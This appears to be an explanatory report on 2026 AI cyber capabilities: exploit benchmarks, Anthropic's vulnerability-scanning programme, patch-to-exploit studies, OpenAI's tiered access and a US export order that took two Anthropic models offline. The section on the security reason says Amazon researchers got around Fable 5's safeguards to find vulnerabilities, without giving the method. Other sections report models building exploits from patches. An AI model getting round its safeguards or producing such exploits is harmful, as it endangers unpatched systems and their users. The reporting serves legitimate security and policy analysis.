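Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence two days after the June launch. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits. The index had risen steadily since early 2025, and the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

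Those intervals overlap, but more specific tests found a wide gap between the models. ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, so neither is entirely independent of the company. According to Epoch AI, some people had found the two models about equal because they used results from the early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

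Epoch AI was much less certain about the model's advantage in finding flaws. It found that 21 large organisations added 142% more serious vulnerabilities to the public catalogue in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The new model may explain some of this rise, but the organisations had also begun to spend far more on searching, partly with Anthropic's credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms about flaws and rating their severity more accurately, which saves a good deal of work because people have to check every report.

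### The sceptics' evidence

The model's best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl's code. The project's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and the other an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the attention around Mythos Preview an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" and said he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

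Curl is a hard test because those earlier tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities, which its developers had fixed. In Firefox, a much larger program, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in a single version, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions before. The curl result is a good reason to doubt that the model finds flaws everywhere, but it doesn't invalidate the Firefox result. Mozilla's comparison does have the same weakness as Epoch AI's count, because nobody held the effort constant.

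AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, raised a different objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported testing small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used as its main examples. He gave each model only the relevant piece of code and asked whether that code was vulnerable. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the more subtle OpenBSD flaw. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

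Much of the difficulty in finding a flaw is knowing where to look, and Fort had shown the models where. One of his prompts also hinted at the flaw. He later ran the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one of the six consistently recognised that it was safe. The others would have warned developers about a flaw that no longer existed. Fort acknowledges that his tests did not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

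The security company Semgrep tried the experiment without such hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), reports that Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. AISLE answered in *System Over Model* that its own scanning tool had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with small models, without hand-picked code. The penetration tester's essay notes that AISLE made no such claim about OpenBSD.

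Both experiments used flaws that Anthropic had selected from its model's successes, which gives Mythos Preview an advantage. A fairer test would also include flaws that other models had found and Mythos Preview had missed. Even so, AISLE's work makes it likely that attackers could already find some serious flaws with cheap models, and that withholding Mythos Preview would not prevent this. It gives much less reason to doubt the gap in exploit building, because AISLE tested that skill only by asking models to describe how an exploit might work.

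The security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 when both worked from source code alone, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, gives the number of flaws at each stage, from suspected to patched.

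| Stage, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nearly 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Its severity ratings had looked better in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of them in a sample of 198. Anthropic calculated that if the same rates held for the unchecked flaws, the model would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. In April, Anthropic said it sent the most severe flaws to reviewers first. If it continued to do so, the unchecked ones may be less serious.

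The last two rows don't follow directly from the rows above. Some maintainers had asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include 175 unchecked flaws that have only the model's own rating. The table leaves out the more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found with the model, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not publish a comparable breakdown for those.

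Most of the delay comes from work that people do. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. For each one, Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. After a flaw is reported, the project's maintainers have to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a high or critical flaw.

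Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also describes patching as the new bottleneck. It cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used open-source projects. In 94% of those projects, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

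Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched, but this somewhat overstates the problem. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed some patches released without an announcement. Companies that repair their own code can move faster, as Mozilla did. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The backlog was worst in open-source projects, where one company's model can produce more reports than a few volunteers can handle.

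Anthropic responded on 2 June by announcing that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It also said that its support would gradually move from finding flaws to fixing them.

### How a patch can help attackers

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a published patch into an exploit. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that is still present on unpatched machines.

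The researchers gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two. The researchers also tested 21 Windows patches, for which the models could not see the source code. Mythos Preview again built eight exploits, while Opus 4.8 built none. Each Windows exploit cost about $2,000 and gave a low-privilege account full control of the machine.

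Installing patches takes much longer. Firefox updates itself, but the patches in the study took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Mozilla's public code. Microsoft's automatic system for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. In 2017, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

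An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests also used the JavaScript engine by itself, without the rest of the browser's defences. But many organisations schedule their updates assuming that experts need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, and for a good share of these flaws that was no longer true. Hospitals and factories are especially exposed, because they often can't restart their equipment whenever a patch arrives.

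### OpenAI's tiers of access

OpenAI took a different route to a staggered release. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with safeguards, and gave people it had vetted a version that refused less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels on 7 May:

| Level | Users | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General use, with standard safeguards |
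| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Reviewing code, assessing reported flaws, analysing malware, testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, with stronger identity checks and monitoring | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |

Vetted defenders still could not use the model to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same access. By the time of the fair, OpenAI had reached trusted-access agreements with several governments, including the French and German governments, and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

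During VivaTech, GPT-5.5-Cyber was available as a preview that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI did not expect it to outperform the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. Two days after the fair closed, OpenAI released a version that was also more capable, again only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

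GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compared this with 83.8% for Mythos 5. That lead means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the test's practical maximum. OpenAI's results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, are more informative. GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded with 39.5% of the flaws, compared with 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65% of the flaws can lead to such an exploit, so GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded with roughly three-fifths of the exploitable ones.

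## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

No EU body could use Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026, although some British financial institutions had access by the end of May, according to The Next Web. The European Commission met Anthropic four or five times after the April announcement but made little progress. In May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the EU access to one of its models that month, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August, and that the Commission would then secure access to Mythos if needed.

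Commission officials planned to fly to San Francisco on 28 May to ask in person for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. They were also negotiating how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. An ENISA official confirmed in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that the agency did not yet have active access.

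### From launch to withdrawal

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, it said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable 5 launch several times in advance and met no objection.

Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Accounts of what happened next differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time to take down both models within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. According to GDN Online, David Sacks, a White House adviser,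 wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix or withdraw the model.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. *The week that changed AI*, Fortune's reconstruction of the dispute (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the restrictions still in place. VivaTech opened the next day, and nobody there knew when the models would return.

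### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. 9to5Mac reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

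On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm, which represented a customer suing over the order, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

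Access to the two models changed as follows:

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public, with safeguards | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, with stricter safeguards | Approved US organisations |
| By 10 September | General public | ENISA also has access |

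The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was 101 days after Bloomberg reported that ENISA would join, and the order had been in force for only 18 of them. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the Commission and Anthropic argued for months about the kind and extent of access. Anthropic was also still coordinating with Washington on which foreign partners could return, even though it no longer needed a licence. The available reporting doesn't show how much of the remaining delay each caused.

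ENISA still had advanced models in the meantime. It had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber from OpenAI and also got the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, but he did not order a general shutdown. Under American export rules, the requirement applied whether that person was in the United States or abroad. If a company gives controlled technology to a French engineer at its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers living in the United States and many of Anthropic's own employees.

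To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which an email address, payment card or location doesn't establish. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

American customers lost the same two models on the same evening, so it is misleading to say that the United States "cut off Europe". Europeans could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

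Some early testers also kept access to Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the American companies Dragos and Cisco, and says that ENISA was cut off. ENISA probably lost only the prospect of access, since an ENISA official had said in early June that the agency was not yet using the model.

The phrase fits the later weeks better. From 26 June, American organisations on the government's list could use Mythos 5, while Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. For Europeans who wanted the strongest model for finding flaws, the return of access was more discriminatory than the shutdown.

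### The legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, publishes lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also privately tell a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence even if the published rules don't require one. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Ignoring such a letter is risky, and Lutnick warned Anthropic of possible criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

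He cited two grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

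Lawyers had the most trouble with the idea that using a model over the internet is an export. If a lawyer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check a contract, the model runs in a data centre and only the answer is sent to her. She doesn't receive the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that companies relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would have little purpose if BIS already had that power.

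Mayer Brown also notes that the law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not identify that item. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only weights. The firm adds that the military intelligence ground is tied to particular countries, yet the order applied to every foreigner in the world, treating a Danish hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service. It accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

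Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further, suggesting that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic withdrew its models under a rule that did not apply to them, though a company facing criminal charges would still have good reason to comply before disputing the order.

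On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

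Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that Kessler said it didn't need one because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This sign-off is a different procedure from the consultation the four members had asked about.

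### The lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and was building its platform on the model. It also had developers working from Canada, so even a version of Fable 5 limited to Americans would have shut out part of its staff.

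The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that no existing export category covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on either argument. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Another customer would have to sue during a future shutdown to test the government's interpretation of the law, and a short shutdown could again end before a court rules.

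### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government regarded this as a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because they were below the level of Mythos.

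Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and the results were unremarkable. It later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that result is right, the order could not keep this ability away from China, because a Chinese company already offered it.

The company also said that no developer could currently make safeguards that nobody could get around. It aimed to make any way around its own either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect misuse quickly. It warned that government recalls of models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

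Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders supported its view of the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to its contents. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government published no technical evaluation for comparison. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments through the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

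The two sides were partly talking about different risks. Anthropic's tests covered what the researchers had obtained from the model. The government also seems to have worried about what someone might obtain later, since only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A modest finding could reasonably cause alarm if it suggested that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believed. But justifying that alarm would require evidence that the method could be extended to more dangerous tasks, and the government has not published any.

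Officials had other reasons to distrust the company. In May, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many overseas, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the administration's reported concerns.

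Some observers suspected that politics played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in February the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Their bad relationship may explain why the government moved so quickly and why so few officials trusted Anthropic's assurances. It can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release, despite being on much better terms with that company.

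Anthropic eventually settled the technical dispute by adding a stricter classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

### Amazon's part

Peter DeSantis, an Amazon executive, was among the four people Nolan interviewed for her report from VivaTech. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

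The Information first reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with officials, and the Wall Street Journal followed with details of a conversation with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Reuters then found its own source, whose account appears in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune that Jassy mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so the same day, and said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models, not only Anthropic's.

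All of this comes from anonymous sources, but four major news organisations reported the central claim, at least two of them using their own sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. So there is little doubt that Amazon's finding led to the order, and good evidence that Jassy told Bessent about it.

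It is less certain that Jassy's call was decisive. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had made one. At least five other companies had contacted officials. There is also no evidence that Jassy asked for export controls, which took a product away from Amazon's own cloud customers and hurt a company in which Amazon had invested billions.

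### Rules for new models since June

On 2 June, ten days before the order that took the models offline, President Trump signed an executive order setting out a voluntary process for powerful new models. It directed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to let a Commerce Department agency see major models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 3(c) of the executive order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

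OpenAI was the next company to release a major model, announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited access to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

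Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could get early access to new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republication of the CNBC report.

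Officials finished the framework for the voluntary process in early August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they discussed it with the leading companies but did not publish it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from American companies, according to The Wall Street Journal. People familiar with it said companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). On 9 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release the text. In early November the administration was still refusing to share information about it, according to The Information.

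Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system, both in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in the legal publication Lawfare. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He also argues that other companies can see from the order against Anthropic what could happen if they refuse.

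The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which is not one of Trump's usual opponents, shares this criticism and described the process as a "licensing system in disguise". Kessler's testimony supports this view. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The comparison with licensing is useful, though the voluntary process is less orderly. A normal licensing law sets requirements and a procedure, and usually gives companies a way to appeal. The voluntary process has no public equivalent of any of these. A company can legally decline to take part, but it would then have to guess whether the Commerce Department would send it a letter.

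On 29 September the White House added a set of voluntary commitments called the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). In December six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised safety teams and outside auditors, which are part of carrying out the accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures may give officials better information about how companies manage risks, but they do not resolve the legal questions about the June order.

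The government could issue a similar order again, because it has kept the right to restore the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no court has rejected its reading of the law. But another sudden withdrawal seems less likely than it was in June, because companies now show officials their models before launch and have strong reasons to settle disagreements in private.

For Europe, a long wait for new models is probably the more common risk. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. ENISA finally got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider cited by Techzine, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original model, did not have the new version either.

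## What speakers at VivaTech meant by sovereignty

When VivaTech opened on 17 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for five days. Many speakers concluded that Europe needed "sovereignty", but they meant different things by it. Aidan Gomez and Arthur Mensch, who run AI companies based outside the United States, wanted infrastructure and AI companies that a country or its allies control. Peter DeSantis of Amazon thought control over data and rules was enough. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, cared most about whether a country could keep operating if it lost a supplier.

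### Owning the technology

Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, gave the strictest definition. He told Nolan that sovereignty must start with chips, power and data centres under national control, and with AI that runs privately on them. In the AFP interview that eNCA published, he asked for "a set of technical guarantees", meaning that the country controls the infrastructure and a domestic company runs it. Otherwise, he said, a country's data, industry and defence will be "what others allow".

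Hardly any country could meet that standard. Gomez accepts that models take enormous resources to develop and that most countries can't build their own. He therefore wants governments to work together to build up several "champions" across the democracies.

Cohere would be one of the champions. In May it announced it was buying the German startup Aleph Alpha, with backing from the Canadian and German governments. The merged company, worth about $20 billion, has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. In June Cohere was preparing to raise more money. Europe is its second-largest source of revenue. It runs no data centres and plans to install its software on infrastructure owned by local companies such as Mistral or Deutsche Telekom.

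A French ministry that bought a model from Cohere would not be sovereign by Gomez's own definition, because the supplier isn't French. An alliance moves the dependence from the United States, which was also a friendly country, to another friendly country. His best reply is that the software would run on a local company's machines, so Cohere could not simply turn it off from Toronto as Anthropic did from San Francisco. That protects a model the customer has already installed, but they would still need Cohere for the next version.

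Mensch, the head of Mistral, wants Europe to invest in every layer "from electricity to applications", largely for economic reasons. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* describes the case he made to a parliamentary inquiry in May. He argued that cloud companies earn little from storage and ordinary computing, and that growth and profit now come from AI, which turns electricity into tokens that customers pay for. In his view, a European company that competes on cheap storage will never become large enough to challenge the Americans, so it should begin with AI and use the profits to expand into the lower layers. He said Europe had two years to act.

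At the G7 lunch on 17 June, Mensch talked mainly about electricity, according to The Next Web's *France thinks cheap power is its AI edge*. He warned that if France sells its surplus nuclear power to American companies, they will sell it back as AI at ten times the price. One supercomputer that the Japanese investor SoftBank plans in northern France would draw between 3 and 5 gigawatts, while all the country's data centres together are allocated less than one. The main obstacle, though, is delivering power rather than generating it. Journal du Net's *IA : la bataille de la souveraineté se jouera-t-elle d'abord sur l'électricité* (2026) reports that Mensch had pointed to grids that can't deliver power where AI companies need it.

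Mistral would gain more than almost anyone from this programme. Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports that about 75% of Mistral's sales are in Europe and that Mensch wants public procurement to favour European businesses. Investors evidently liked the argument. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

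Mistral itself is far from having a European stack. It has borrowed money to buy Nvidia chips, as The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* notes, and Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX are among the investors in its planned €30–50 billion "AI Campus". Mensch also admitted that week that "we do not yet own the best language models", according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

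An incomplete stack can still be useful. Mistral releases open-weight models, so a customer can keep a copy running whatever happens to Mistral or its chip supplier. Mensch told the Indian AI summit that everyone who runs AI "should have access to the on and off button", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral's Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. Open weights already come close to that. The rest of his plan is more convincing as industrial policy than as protection against a cut-off, because the chips would come last.

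Both men's plans rely on champions. *VivaTech Again Calls For AI Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary on the fair by the research firm Verdantix, warns that a single national champion could become a monopoly and slow innovation. It recommends that Mistral, Aleph Alpha, data-centre operators and industrial companies pool their resources instead.

### Control without ownership

DeSantis told Nolan that no nation, including the United States, has truly sovereign infrastructure, and that aiming for it is unrealistic. He would keep sensitive data inside the country and give governments or companies clear control over how AI is governed. He thinks large shared data centres, which his employer rents out, are the most practical way to do this while keeping cost and power use manageable.

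He is right about the infrastructure. American chip designers rely on a Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on Dutch machines. Other speakers with American business partners took a similar view. Ana Paula Assis, a senior vice-president at IBM, told Reuters that sovereignty meant "having control where it matters", wherever the technology came from. François Bitouzet, who runs VivaTech, which has both American and European sponsors, suggested using European products for the most critical parts of a system and global partners elsewhere.

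The shutdown of 12 June is a serious problem for DeSantis's version of sovereignty, because control over how a company uses a model is of little use if someone else decides whether the model is available. A bank in Lyon could have kept every file in France and written its own rules for what its staff might ask Fable 5, and it would still have lost the model at the same moment as everyone else.

DeSantis could answer that the order affected two models but not cloud services. A large cloud company's customers can often choose among several developers' models and switch within hours, while a small national provider may have less to offer. He could add that shared dependence also protects Europe, because Washington has reasons to avoid a dispute with the country that makes its chip-making machines. The first answer is stronger, because making those machines did not protect Europe on 12 June.

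### Being able to act, and having access

Wildberger said that rules can change overnight and that "sovereignty means we can still act if things like that happen", Davies reported. He rejected isolation and called for "openness from a position of strength". Germany plans to quadruple its AI capacity by 2030 and is working on a sovereign cloud. At a side event, Wildberger asked governments to become early customers of European technology companies, The Innovator reported. In their joint declaration, France and Germany promised a way to assess Europe's critical digital dependencies and a list of local alternatives to foreign services.

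As a minister, Wildberger has a political interest in helping German technology companies, and his definition is vague enough to suit most of them. He did not say how long or how well a ministry should be able to keep working without its supplier, so almost any purchase from a German company could count as progress toward sovereignty.

But his definition has an advantage over the others, because an organisation can test it. A hospital could switch off its American AI model for a day and record which work stops. It might find that it needs a substitute within minutes for reading scans, but could go a month without the tool that drafts its newsletters. Under a rule based on the supplier's nationality, the hospital would have to replace both.

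In private, European governments were also trying to keep their access to American models. At the start of the G7 summit, representatives of several member countries talked with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" arrangement that would let allies use the restricted models. European leaders did not intend to confront Donald Trump over the order, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. Mensch accepted that sharing among partners might be useful, but warned that it should not distract Europe from building its own industry.

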